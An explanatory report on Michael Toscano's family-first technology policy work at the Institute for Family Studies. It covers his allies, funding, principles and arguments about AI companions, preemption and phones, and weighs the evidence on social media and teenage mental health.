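# Michael Toscano's family-first approach to technology policy

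## Who Michael Toscano is and what his initiative does

Michael Toscano is a writer and policy researcher who directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that studies marriage and family life. He argues that smartphones, social media and, more recently, chatbots built to act as friends or lovers harm children and discourage adults from marrying and having children. He wants governments to regulate these products. His main audience is other conservatives, many of whom would rather leave these decisions to the market and parents.

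### From marriage research to technology policy

IFS started in 2009 and was called the Ridge Foundation until 2013, according to InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups. Its founder, Brad Wilcox, also directs the National Marriage Project at the University of Virginia. For most of its history, the institute has published on divorce, marriage rates and the advantages of two-parent homes, and liberal groups have attacked it for promoting heterosexual marriage. It is small, with five employees and revenue of about $1.37 million for 2023, according to Cause IQ's *The Institute for Family Studies*, a summary of its tax data.

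According to a 2024 staff page, Toscano was executive director of the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), which more than doubled its budget and quadrupled its research output under him. The budget claim looks right, because IFS reported revenue of $577,220 in 2018, well under half the 2023 figure. By 2025 he had left that job, which Carter Skeel now holds, to become a senior fellow and lead the institute's technology initiative full time. The IFS page *Michael Toscano* also lists him as co-founder of the Faith Family Technology Network, a discussion group of religious leaders, technologists and policy writers. His earlier writing includes *What Does Bowdoin Teach?* (2013), a study with Peter Wood of how one liberal arts college shapes its students.

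Toscano traces the institute's interest in technology to a 2019 event that he and Wilcox held with several dozen mothers in Richmond, Virginia. He told his colleague Chris Bullivant, in *Putting Family First in Technology*, that the mothers said "in no uncertain terms" that the biggest threat to their families was their children's electronic addiction. Toscano says he had cared about the subject for decades and had thought himself "a loner", but after Richmond it became a major focus for IFS. The story comes from an in-house interview, and a few dozen women at a family-policy event are not a representative sample of American parents. It does explain why IFS took up the subject, and it helps explain why the initiative treats parents as its constituency and talks about addiction more than about issues such as privacy or monopoly.

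### What the initiative produces

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), on its page *Family First Technology Initiative*, promises original reports, model policies and evaluations of how new technologies, including AI, affect American families. Much of the initiative's output is polling. Toscano ran one of the first national surveys on AI companions, and the initiative regularly polls the public on current political questions. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year block on state AI laws, IFS and the polling firm YouGov found that voters opposed it by 3 to 1, and those aged 18 to 34 by 7 to 1. In September 2026, a week after New York City's public schools announced a pause on AI, *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel, 2026) reported that 75% of parents favoured a pause on AI in schools and 25% opposed one.

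IFS polled on the state-law block while campaigning against it, and few respondents could have had a settled view on such a technical question, so the wording probably affected their answers. The schools figures add up to 100, with no share for parents who had no opinion. Still, margins this wide are hard to explain by wording alone, and they are useful to legislators who want to know whether a vote is politically safe.

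The initiative's other main product is model laws, draft provisions that state legislators can adapt and introduce. They cover social media, app stores, smart devices and pornography sites. An early example is a brief that IFS wrote with the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a religious-conservative think tank in Washington. The Daily Citizen welcomed the brief's five proposals on behalf of the Christian group Focus on the Family in *Pro-Family Think Tanks Offer Smart Policy Ideas Protecting Children from Big Tech*.

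Estimates of how much legislation this work has produced vary. IFS quotes Bloomberg as saying that at least nine states have adopted the institute's social media recommendations. IFS credits the initiative with more than a dozen laws. Toscano told Bullivant the number was several dozen, but he was describing the work of a whole coalition, to which IFS had "contributed". All three figures could be true, but none shows how much IFS's drafts added to what legislators would have passed anyway.

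The initiative also publishes longer policy briefs. In *Building a Family-first Digital Economy*, published in August, Cochrane (2026) argued that people produce nearly all the data behind AI jointly, so families and communities should share in governing the systems that run on it. He asked Congress and the states to create a right of "collective informational bargaining", under which groups would negotiate over their data somewhat as a union negotiates over pay. This proposal goes well beyond keeping children off pornography sites, and it suggests that the initiative now also wants to change the business model of the whole industry.

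IFS takes part in court cases through amicus briefs, which people outside a case submit to inform the judges. Wilcox and other scholars, including the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, filed one supporting a Texas law on pornography sites. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025. Toscano has also taken the argument to regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, included his biography in its *Attention Economy Speaker Bios* for an event it held on products that compete for users' attention.

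### Staff and allies

A small group does this work. Jared Hayden, a policy fellow with a degree in religion from Westminster Theological Seminary, works on children's online safety. The Institute for Family Studies page *Jared Hayden* lists his subjects as social media, chatbots, AI in education and the effects of AI on older people. Daniel Cochrane joined as senior fellow for AI and data governance. He told Toscano in *5 Questions With Family Studies* that family-first technology makes the well-being of American families "the primary goal of innovation". Wilcox gives the work academic credibility, and Ken Burchfiel shared the work on the schools survey.

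Hayden and Cochrane both previously worked at the Heritage Foundation, the large Washington think tank that is the initiative's most important ally. Hayden was a research associate in its centre for life, religion and family, according to MCC's *Jared Hayden*, a speaker page from a Hungarian college. Cochrane was a senior researcher at its Center for Technology and the Human Person. While there, he and his colleagues Wes Hodges and Annie Chestnut Tutor wrote analyses of the 2025 bill, which Toscano calls critical to defeating the block on state AI laws. Heritage also gave the initiative an Innovation Prize for its work on children's safety online.

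Toscano's closest collaborators at EPPC have been Clare Morell and Brad Littlejohn, who was a fellow there until 2025. They wrote "A Future for the Family", a January 2025 statement of principles, with Toscano, Jon Askonas of Catholic University and a co-author at the Heritage Foundation.

The Faith Family Technology Network reaches further. It now lobbies against legislation the AI industry favors, but AI and Faith's *AIF Advisors Glen Weyl and Ben Olsen Receive Major Peacebuilders Award* traces the network, a weekly gathering, to a Microsoft initiative on technology and religion. Its executive director, Ben Olsen, worked on responsible AI at both Meta and Microsoft. AI and Faith's *Responsible AI with a Lens on Children and the Family #63* calls Olsen the network's founder, while IFS calls Toscano a co-founder.

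The network is a weekly discussion group that also lobbies on AI policy. Andrew Chow reported in TIME (*How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, 2025) that Toscano and Littlejohn lead it together, and that in 2025 its members circulated letters from faith leaders against blocking state AI laws. They also kept a back channel to the team behind *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A working group from the network shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions.

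### Who pays

The public record only partly shows who funds the Institute for Family Studies (IFS). Grantable's *The Institute for Family Studies*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists 11 grantmakers that gave IFS about $1.1 million between 2020 and 2024. The Vine and Branches Foundation gave the most, $300,000. The Diana Davis Spencer Foundation was second with $250,000, including $150,000 designated for "teen mental health". Heritage's prize was worth $50,000.

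The list omits the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, a long-standing conservative funder that gave IFS between $50,000 and $150,000 a year from 2013 to 2024, according to InfluenceWatch. The grants that Grantable lists for 2020 to 2023 total about $880,000, a fifth of IFS's $4.3 million income in those years. Even if Bradley gave $150,000 in each of those years, roughly two-thirds of the income would have no named source in these records.

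The largest single grant among them comes from outside the conservative movement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and other powerful technologies, gave $550,000 for an IFS project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to its *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). Its *2025 Grants* also lists the project. The grant equals about 40% of IFS's total 2023 revenue. Toscano has since appeared on the Future of Life Institute Podcast to discuss AI companions and the case for governing technology across society as a whole. None of the named funders is a technology company, but IFS's AI work has a large backer with its own reasons for wanting tighter control of AI. IFS had opposed phones and social media for years before it received that money.

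### Terms the debate depends on

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. If someone libels a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not the network. Toscano complained to Bullivant that federal judges then read the provision so broadly that platforms escaped practically all liability. Chatbots raise a newer problem, because their text comes from the company's own system rather than from another user, and lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 covers it. In 2025 Toscano and Wilcox signed a declaration that asks Congress to remove any such protection for AI-generated content.

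Age verification laws require a site, app or app store to check a user's age before giving access. The user has to show an identity document, for instance, or let software estimate their age from a photograph. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Most of the constitutional objections arise because adults have to pass the same check as children. Toscano wants a federal law for pornography sites, with stronger enforcement than the states can manage, and has praised Senator Mike Lee's SCREEN Act as a model.

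Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In this debate it nearly always means stopping the states from regulating AI, and a moratorium does this for a fixed period. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have lasted ten years. It also tied federal broadband money to the states' compliance, as the National Association of Evangelicals explained in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, publicised a letter from faith leaders opposing the attempt and another IFS poll that found 3-to-1 opposition. Because Congress has passed few technology laws of its own, blocking the states can leave no rules at all. Toscano believed that would have repeated the mistake of Section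 230 by protecting a young industry from liability before anyone knew what harm it might do.

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs or markets as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. People also confide in general-purpose assistants, so anyone drafting a law on AI companions has to decide whether to cover those too.

### The split on the right

American conservatives have campaigned against television shows, video gambling and online pornography, but Littlejohn (2025), in *The family and technology*, observes that they usually objected to what was on the screen and seldom to the screen itself. Toscano and his allies object to the screen, which sets them against two other groups on the right. Free-market conservatives distrust regulation. They expect parents and competition to deal with bad products better than officials would, and they worry about what a government might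 do with new powers over speech. The technology investors and executives who backed Trump want AI built quickly and with few legal limits, a position its critics call accelerationism. Early in 2025 the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* credited Trump's victory to a coalition of pro-family and technological interests and urged the two to govern together. By December Chow was describing a widening rift. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president for mandatory testing and government approval of AI models, while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the prevailing view in the White House favored light regulation and the removal of most state AI laws. A month later the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026) counted Hawley, Florida's governor Ron DeSantis and the Texas attorney general Ken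 Paxton among the Republicans taking on the industry. The camps overlap, and people within the same institution can disagree. Some people at the American Enterprise Institute, long a home of free-market economics, signed Toscano's statement.

Conservatives disagree about two questions. The first is whether phones, social media and AI companions harm children and keep adults from forming families, or have merely spread at the same time as troubles with other causes. The second is whether law is the right remedy, or whether parents, schools and rival companies can address the harm with less risk to privacy and free speech. A conservative can fully agree with Toscano about the harm and still oppose a legal remedy.

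## Toscano's argument that technology should serve the family

In *Technology for the American Family*, an essay for the policy quarterly National Affairs, Askonas and Toscano (2025) argue that technology has contributed to the decline of marriage. They find the usual conservative explanations incomplete, whether these blame a culture that prizes careers and independence or the cost of housing and child care. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Norway and China have very different cultures and economies, yet all four have trouble with family formation, stable marriages and fertility. Askonas and Toscano point to the inventions these countries share, including the car, chemical contraceptives, factory robots and social media. They conclude that conservatives need a general theory of technological change, because campaigns against one harmful product at a time will not be enough.

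The comparison is weaker than it looks because all four countries also grew richer and more urban over the same decades and sent far more women to school and university. Technology helped cause some of those changes, but if "technology" includes all of them, it includes most of what separates modern life from earlier life, and the theory becomes very hard to test. Askonas and Toscano's history of what families used to do is better supported.

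### How work left the home

The word "economy" comes from the Greek *oikonomia*, the art of managing a household. Until the late 18th century, Askonas and Toscano write, families made cloth, candles, food and wine at home or in attached workshops and fields, even when they meant to sell them. Industrialisation moved this work to factories, large farms and offices, and households became mainly places of consumption. Women and children came to depend on men's wages, which some men spent in the new gin palaces. Later, the car, home appliances and power tools let couples manage without much help from their children or neighbours. Askonas and Toscano argue that families weakened because their members needed one another less in practical ways.

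Askonas and Toscano's remedy is to give the household useful work again. They want men and women to rely on each other in ways that support raising children. They also want work that builds character and leaves families in control of their own lives.

For working-class men, mutual reliance depends mostly on a steady job, since most women prefer a husband who has one. Askonas and Toscano therefore want to slow automation in industries such as trucking, which they regard as unusually good for marriage. They credit the idea to David Ricardo, the economist best known for defending free trade, who they say suggested a gradually shrinking tax or tariff on a disruptive new industry. Slowing a change can be worthwhile even when nobody can stop it, because it gives people who lose their jobs time to find other work.

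Their argument about character draws on the sociologist Richard Sennett, who visited a Boston bakery twice, about 25 years apart. In the 1970s the bakers made the bread together over hot ovens and knew their trade. By the second visit the staff ran the machines from a computer screen, never touched the dough and needed no baking skills. Their argument about control uses the social critic Ivan Illich's distinction between "autonomous" tools, which people can maintain themselves, and "heteronomous" ones, which depend on distant specialists. A simple petrol car is autonomous because a local mechanic can fix it with common tools. A new car contains about 1,400 chips, and the makers of some electric models can remotely change how those cars run.

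These standards can conflict. A family can repair a car in its own driveway, but the car also comes first on Askonas and Toscano's list of inventions that disrupted families. They recommend Starlink, the satellite internet service, to self-reliant households, although its users depend entirely on one distant company. They could answer that Starlink lets a rural family earn a living at home, which seems a fair exchange. But then someone has to weigh one good against another in each case, and Illich's distinction does not settle which matters more.

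Askonas and Toscano see hope in people earning a living at home. They call this the "third oikos", the first two being the pre-industrial household and the factory economy. Fast internet, video calls and 3D printers let people produce from home again, now as part of global supply chains. Toscano has since started a project on the idea with the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank where Askonas is a senior fellow. The project interviews people who use new technology to run a home and a business together.

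Askonas and Toscano leave out who benefited from the arrangements they praise. They credit reformers of the late 19th and early 20th centuries with repairing the family, partly through hiring and welfare rules that favoured married men, and say that Americans have undone almost all of this since the 1960s. In *Couple Up*, a review of Melinda Cooper's *Family Values*, Brouillette (2017) relays Cooper's point that the mid-century system gave full social protection to white married men and that few African American men ever earned the unionised "family wage". Readers who never accepted the male breadwinner as the model will not see his disappearance simply as decline. Askonas and Toscano allow that the family can take many forms, "but not every kind", and want local people to decide which technologies suit them. They do not say which kinds fall outside the limit, though the statement Toscano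 helped write that same winter is more specific.

### The ten principles

*A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025) argues that soldiers, bureaucrats and corporations shaped modern technology for their own purposes without regard to families, and that the market has failed to correct this. The religious magazine First Things published the statement on 29 January 2025. Toscano wrote it with Askonas, Clare Morell, Brad Littlejohn and Emma Waters, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation. According to Angelus News, their four institutions sponsored the wider initiative behind the statement.

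The 28 signatories included Heritage's president Kevin Roberts, the Princeton legal philosopher Robert P. George, Patrick Deneen of Notre Dame, the Southern Baptist leader Albert Mohler, and Oren Cass, founder of the economic think tank American Compass. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, was the only serving elected official. No prominent technology founder signed, although IFS talks of governing together with the technology right.

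| Theme | What the principles ask for |
|---|---|
| Birth, sex and death (1–3) | Treat disease instead of pursuing radical life extension, and ease terminal illness instead of hastening death. Support women's natural ability to conceive and bear children. Protect sexuality from violent pornography, deepfakes, AI sexual companions and sex robots. |
| Childhood and devices (4–5) | Encourage free play in place of phones and social media, and move screens out of the centre of the classroom. Oppose software that profits from compulsive use, and make sure nobody needs a smartphone to take part in society. |
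| Control over technology (6–7) | Give citizens ownership of their data and a say over the algorithms behind their feeds. Favour right-to-repair laws and open-source software, and oppose mandates for electric vehicles. |
| Work and the household (8–9) | Prefer tools that add to workers' skill over tools that replace them. Remove barriers to home production and encourage flexible work, while keeping managers from intruding on family life. |
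| Shared projects (10) | Revive crewed spaceflight and rewild parts of the American West. End subsidies for substitutes such as lab-grown meat. |

These demands rest on the rule that technology becomes dangerous when it stops supplementing human goods and threatens to replace them. Littlejohn, Morell and Waters developed the rule in *Stop Hacking Humans*, published in The New Atlantis, where they distinguish technology that heals people from technology that "hacks" them. A hack offers a technique for meeting a real desire, but it bypasses an ordinary human function and brings pleasure or profit now at the expense of a person's or a society's health later. By this test, calling grandparents on Zoom between visits is fine, but letting the calls replace the visits is not. Handing a toddler a tablet at every tantrum also fails, because the child does not learn self-control.

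### Remote work and the robot cradle

How the rule applies to remote-work software depends heavily on who is using it. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Introducing The Third Oikos*, Toscano cites research by Lyman Stone and Adam Ozimek, who found that remote work gave mothers more time with their children and raised birth rates among women who already had children. Unmarried women who worked from home were also more likely to intend to marry. Part of this could be selection, since women who want a family have good reason to seek jobs they can do at home. The software saves a mother her commute, but it may deprive someone who lives alone of most of the day's company. Toscano concedes this "dark side" and cites the economist Christos Makridis, who found that among people in their early thirties in remote-heavy work, socialising had fallen from 70% to 55% of leisure time since 2019.

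The same program supplements family life in one home and substitutes for human company in another. The rule works reasonably well as advice to a household, which knows its own circumstances, but it is much less useful to a legislator, who has to write one law for both homes.

The SNOO, a bassinet that rocks and shushes a baby through the night, is a harder case. It meets a real need by taking over something parents have always done, so on a strict reading it is a substitute. *On Not Losing Our Minds to Technology* (Front Porch Republic, 2024) takes that view, and sees both the $1,700 machine and parents' fury when theirs stopped working as signs of a lost comfort with "the manual labor of caring for other people". But a nurse with several babies born dependent on opiates cannot hold all of them all night, and hospitals also use the SNOO to soothe these babies, as Aronowitz mentions in an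 interview with its inventor, Harvey Karp (*Three Questions About…Baby Sleep*).

Toscano's own historical account offers a defence of the parents. If cars and appliances helped to break up the network of kin and neighbours, a couple alone with a newborn may be using the SNOO to replace a missing grandmother rather than themselves. Andy Crouch, a Christian writer on technology, makes a related point in the Institute for Family Studies' *Life in the Third Oikos*, describing the "sheer relief" of living in a community that shares the household's burdens. The fuller test from The New Atlantis handles this case better than the slogan does because it requires long-term harm. Without evidence that the rocking leaves babies or parents worse off, the SNOO is not a hack. This requirement also means that critics cannot use the principle to condemn a product until someone has researched its effects.

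### Fertility and the technology right

The rule causes the most political trouble when applied to fertility. Littlejohn, Morell and Waters object to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which the principle on women's natural ability to bear children does not name. They argue that IVF moves conception to the laboratory and leaves the cause of infertility untreated, and that parents who order and screen embryos may come to see children as products. Gender is less prominent, and none of the ten principles mentions it, though the statement's introduction raises the question of whether people can change genders and the New Atlantis essay treats surgery for gender dysphoria as a hack. Toscano signed the statement but did not write that essay.

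Few Americans share the objection to IVF. In a May 2024 Gallup poll cited in the Star Tribune's *The world isn't ready for what comes after IVF*, 82% called the procedure morally acceptable, and Trump promised to protect it. The issue also divides the people the statement was meant to unite. R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things and a signatory, sees opposition to progressive politics as common ground with investors such as Marc Andreessen. Another signatory, Nathan Pinkoski, thinks the disagreement over contraception and IVF is a sign of an uneasy alliance, according to Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* (2025).

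The co-authors reply that they want better medicine, not less of it. They say governments should fund "restorative" treatment of the conditions behind infertility, which *Trump's IVF Policy Could Be Worse, But It's Still Bad*, in First Things, calls ethically and medically superior to IVF. That cannot be right for every patient, because the co-authors' own list of causes includes a woman's age, which no treatment reverses. They also argue that a well-chosen ban can redirect research, and they credit George W. Bush's limits on embryo research with pushing scientists towards stem cells made from adult tissue. But Shinya Yamanaka, who discovered how to make those cells, worked in Kyoto, where American funding rules did not apply. Their other example, the international phase-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is much stronger.

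A voter can want phones out of schools without having a position on IVF. Toscano and his co-authors put the two issues in one document because they see both as symptoms of the same disorder. This connection makes the programme intellectually interesting, but it probably also loses them allies.

### How the state built Big Tech

Toscano told Bullivant that government helped create the technology industry, which free-market conservatives tend to picture as a triumph of private enterprise that government should leave alone. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for the foundations of the internet, and the government opened the network to business once it was commercially viable. Congress then protected the new companies with Section 230, and the courts stretched that protection. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court also struck down federal limits on indecent material online, a ruling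 Toscano blames for letting pornography sites operate without age checks. With little to fear from lawsuits, he says, companies built their businesses on children's addiction, and social media platforms became "conspiracies against childhood".

His co-authors make the economic argument that part of the harm from compulsive use falls on the user's future self, who never agreed to it. They compare this to pollution, which harms a factory's neighbours but not the buyer of its goods. In *Leaving Home to Save It*, a March 2026 essay in Mere Orthodoxy, Toscano adds evidence from a leaked pitch deck by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. According to one slide, titled "cheap dopamine as an investment thesis", poorer households spend 30–40% more on social media. This is good evidence of how some investors think, but one firm's slide cannot show how a whole industry designs its products.

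Toscano overstates one step in his argument. He told Bullivant that the economist Mariana Mazzucato had shown every underlying technology in the smartphone to be a product of defence and intelligence contracting. Mazzucato claims in *The Entrepreneurial State* that government funded every technology that makes the iPhone "smart", and government funding includes universities, civilian agencies and foreign states. Her claim may be weaker than "every", since a passage quoted in Nintil's *The Entrepreneurial State* has "nearly every".

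Soft Machines' *Did the government build the iPhone?* traces the origins of the phone's parts. GPS is a military system, and accelerometers, which sense how the phone is moving, were first sold for use in missiles. But the camera sensor came from NASA, which wanted cheaper space missions. Researchers at an American university and a Swiss drug company invented the basic liquid crystal display around 1970, a British defence laboratory funded work on the materials at Hull and Dundee, and firms such as Sharp and Toshiba worked out how to mass-produce the screens. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, Mingardi goes further and calls Mazzucato's evidence shaky, because she counts even the unintended effects of government action as industrial policy.

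Toscano's version is therefore wrong as stated, but a weaker version is true and supports his argument nearly as well. Smartphones would not exist in their present form without public money, so regulators are not intruding on something the market made by itself. His claim about legal immunity is less well supported. Video games can be as compulsive as social media, yet their makers mostly publish their own content, which Section 230 does not cover, so immunity may have made the problem worse without creating it.

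### Polanyi and the backlash

Toscano takes his larger theory from Karl Polanyi, an economic historian who argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the English state had created market society by siding with merchants against older rights. Block, in *Polanyi's Double Movement and the Reconstruction of Critical Theory*, describes the "double movement" that followed, in which some groups pushed to extend self-regulating markets and others tried to shield social life from the damage. If the state helped to make the market, protection from it is no more artificial than the market itself, which helps to explain why Toscano cares who paid for the iPhone.

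Toscano applied the idea to AI in *How Trump Can Save the Future* (2025), an Institute for Family Studies essay written for the magazine Compact. In July 2025 the Trump administration released a plan for American "global dominance" in AI. In Toscano's view, the plan made AI a state project and set the government against parents, churches and workers who want protection from the technology, many of whom voted for the administration. He calls their resistance "natural, necessary, and inevitable" and wants the president to broker a settlement.

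A theory that predicts a backlash does not show that the backlash is justified. People have resisted useful inventions as well as harmful ones, and Polanyi himself traced the rise of fascism to the deadlock between markets and social protection. Toscano's best answer is Polanyi's remark that the rate of change often matters as much as its direction. This is a reason to slow down even a beneficial technology if people would otherwise lose their livelihoods faster than they can find new ones. It does not settle how much delay is justified, or what to do about a technology whose benefits are urgently needed.

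Melinda Cooper, writing from the left, criticizes Polanyi for treating family and tradition as outside capitalism and under attack from it. In *On Family Life and Capitalist Governance*, published in Society and Space, she argues that conservatism is as much an expression of capitalism as free-market liberalism is. In her reading, economists such as Gary Becker wanted strong private families to provide the security that the welfare state had offered. Toscano does not answer her in these essays. If he accepted much of her history, he could still say that children need their parents' attention, but he could no longer assume that strengthening the family restrains the market.

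### Three beliefs and a religious answer

Toscano writes in Compact that Americans long believed new technology is inevitable, brings social progress and is neutral between groups. He thinks all three beliefs are collapsing. States have passed dozens of laws that experts told him were impossible. AI executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei warn about their own inventions, and in an Ipsos poll 47% of American adults agreed that AI is bad for humanity. People now sort even light bulbs and cars into Republican and Democratic ones. This is evidence that the public has changed its mind, which matters a great deal in politics, but it does not prove that the old beliefs were false. Toscano also treats resistance to technology as inevitable, which seems odd given that he rejects the idea that technology itself is.

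Toscano's case against technological inevitability is partly personal. About ten years before he wrote the Mere Orthodoxy essay, as a junior employee at a think tank, he heard eminent dinner guests predict that automation would be disastrous and that nothing could be done. He asked why the law could not cap the number of jobs a company automates away, and they laughed. He has since dropped the idea of a cap and prefers training and what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls "pro-worker AI", but he still thinks the guests were wrong to treat the question as absurd.

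Toscano's view of whether technology is neutral follows that of Neil Postman, an American media critic who held that every technology gives some people power over others. Postman, with television and radio in mind, also wrote that parents who cannot control the information reaching their children are "barely a family at all". Askonas and Toscano think the problem is worse now because a household once heard the same broadcast, which a parent could switch off, while a phone shows each child something different in private.

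Toscano judges who should have that power by Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work and society. Askonas and Toscano cite John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on labour, in which the pope called technology man's ally but warned that it could become "almost his enemy" by taking away his work or the satisfaction in it. Toscano also quotes Leo XIV's remark that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. In the Mere Orthodoxy essay he describes his home as a "domestic Church", with prayers before meals and no television, but he rejects retreating into it. He argues that wealthy parents in Silicon Valley can already buy their children a childhood without screens, and that the common good requires governments and communities to "redistribute disconnection" to poorer families. A secular reader can accept that argument on grounds of fairness, without the theology.

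### Rival claimants to the future

Toscano claims in Compact that Silicon Valley and the family are "rival claimants to the future". Technology companies promise a future of machines that surpass people, while families produce the people who will live in it. Askonas and Toscano cite the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that each birth brings something new into the world. The rivalry is most literal with AI companions, which are offered as substitutes for a friend or spouse.

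In January 2025 Toscano was still urging the industry to "work with the one institution" that could give it a bright future, but by November the language had hardened. He has kept talking to people in Silicon Valley, some of whom contacted him after reading the statement. They told him that colleagues believed they were creating a god, and that others had turned to traditional religion in response.

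The strongest reason for technology to serve the family is that a society without children has no future. The argument is weaker when "the family" means a married mother and father, because single parents, unmarried couples and couples who used IVF also raise children. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, Toscano said that the government's case for AI, beating China and growing the economy, carried a "barren" message (quoted in *Excerpts on AI*). *Coming in for a Landing* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), another speaker's talk from the conference's session on technology and the family, argues that people raise children because they expect the future to be better than the present. If that is true, parents may need technological progress, and convincing young adults that technology is ruining the world could discourage them from having children.

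## Whether phones, social media and AI companions harm children and family formation

Toscano's claims about children closely follow those of Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that phones replaced play as the centre of childhood in the early 2010s, and that this caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety, depression and self-harm that followed. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he thinks parents protect children too much in the real world and too little online. He proposes four norms: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and far more unsupervised play and independence.

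Toscano supports much the same programme, and the two men's circles overlap. Haidt and Jean Twenge joined Wilcox's Supreme Court brief on age checks for pornography sites, and Toscano told Bullivant that Jason Carroll and Brian Willoughby signed it too. Carroll and Willoughby have since worked on a survey of AI romance that IFS co-published. *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Hayden's (2025) submission to the White House, cites an article by Twenge in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, as its evidence of an adolescent mental health crisis.

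But Haidt's norms concern childhood, while Toscano believes that technology also keeps adults from marrying and having children. Toscano rests his case partly on Catholic teaching. Haidt, an atheist, devotes a chapter to spiritual life but doesn't recommend any religion. Proof that social media makes 14-year-olds depressed would support nearly all of Haidt's programme but only part of Toscano's.

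### Social media and teenage mental health

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has studied adolescents for 20 years, rejected Haidt's thesis in the journal Nature. In *The great rewiring*, Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argued that studies following teenagers over time suggested that those who were already unwell used the platforms more. Odgers still wants considerable reform of the platforms, but she disputes Haidt's causal claim and objects to age limits and phone bans, which she expects to fail or backfire.

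Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, reply by separating the question of whether social media is safe for a teenager today from the question of whether its spread caused the decline in mental health across whole countries after 2010. They admit the second is harder to answer. They ask readers to judge the first on the balance of probabilities, as a civil jury would, because wrongly delaying a child's first account does little harm. A jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026).

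Part of the dispute is about measurement. In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this average mixes depression with quite different outcomes, such as social well-being. They give Hancock's figures for depression and anxiety alone as 0.13 and 0.18, while After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* gives 0.12 and 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.18 means social media use accounts for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety.

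Haidt and Rausch prefer to compare heavy users with light ones. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. The correlation across all users can still be small, because it includes the many moderate users for whom another half hour makes little difference. About a quarter of the girls were heavy users, so a doubled risk would matter a great deal if social media caused it.

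Studies that follow the same children over time help show whether social media use or mental health problems come first. The After Babel reviewers examined three such studies that Odgers relies on and found that only one, of 597 Canadian pupils, supports her, and only for girls. They contrast it with a study of 6,595 American adolescents, in which using social media for more than three hours a day was associated with a 60% higher risk of later problems such as anxiety and depression. In another American cohort, children whose use rose above their own average had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, while symptoms did not predict later use. The reviewers count a third study on their side, but by their own description it tested only whether early symptoms lead to more use. They also concede that social media use can predict later symptoms without causing them. Bullying at school,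 for instance, could cause both the use and the symptoms.

Experiments deal with that problem directly. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by about a fifth of a standard deviation and anxiety by slightly more. The psychologist Chris Ferguson had pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit too small to distinguish from zero. Other researchers then split his data by the length of the break and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse, while longer ones helped. Withdrawal symptoms could explain this, although critics can fairly ask whether anyone would have chosen that split before seeing the results.

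These trials could overstate or understate the benefits of quitting. Participants know that they have given something up, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But a person who quits alone also loses touch with friends who stay. American students surveyed by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month, but were willing to pay to leave if most of their campus left too. A trial of individual quitters could therefore miss much of the benefit that Haidt expects from a shared norm. Such trials may also reveal little about younger children. One that Haidt and Rausch single out as especially important recruited distressed people aged 17 to 25.

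Economists have also compared places that got fast internet earlier with places that got it later. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found worse mental health after fast internet arrived, especially among young women. Another study found more symptoms of mental illness at American colleges soon after Facebook reached each campus. The Facebook study is more useful for judging social media, because broadband also brought games, pornography and streaming video.

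Together, this evidence makes it likely that heavy use harms some teenagers, girls more than boys, and that the average effect is modest. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), which compares ways of improving well-being, is more cautious. It describes most of the evidence in the 2026 World Happiness Report, which includes Haidt and Rausch's chapter, as correlational or about internet use in general. Even a modest effect could hurt a very large number of people when nearly every teenager uses the product.

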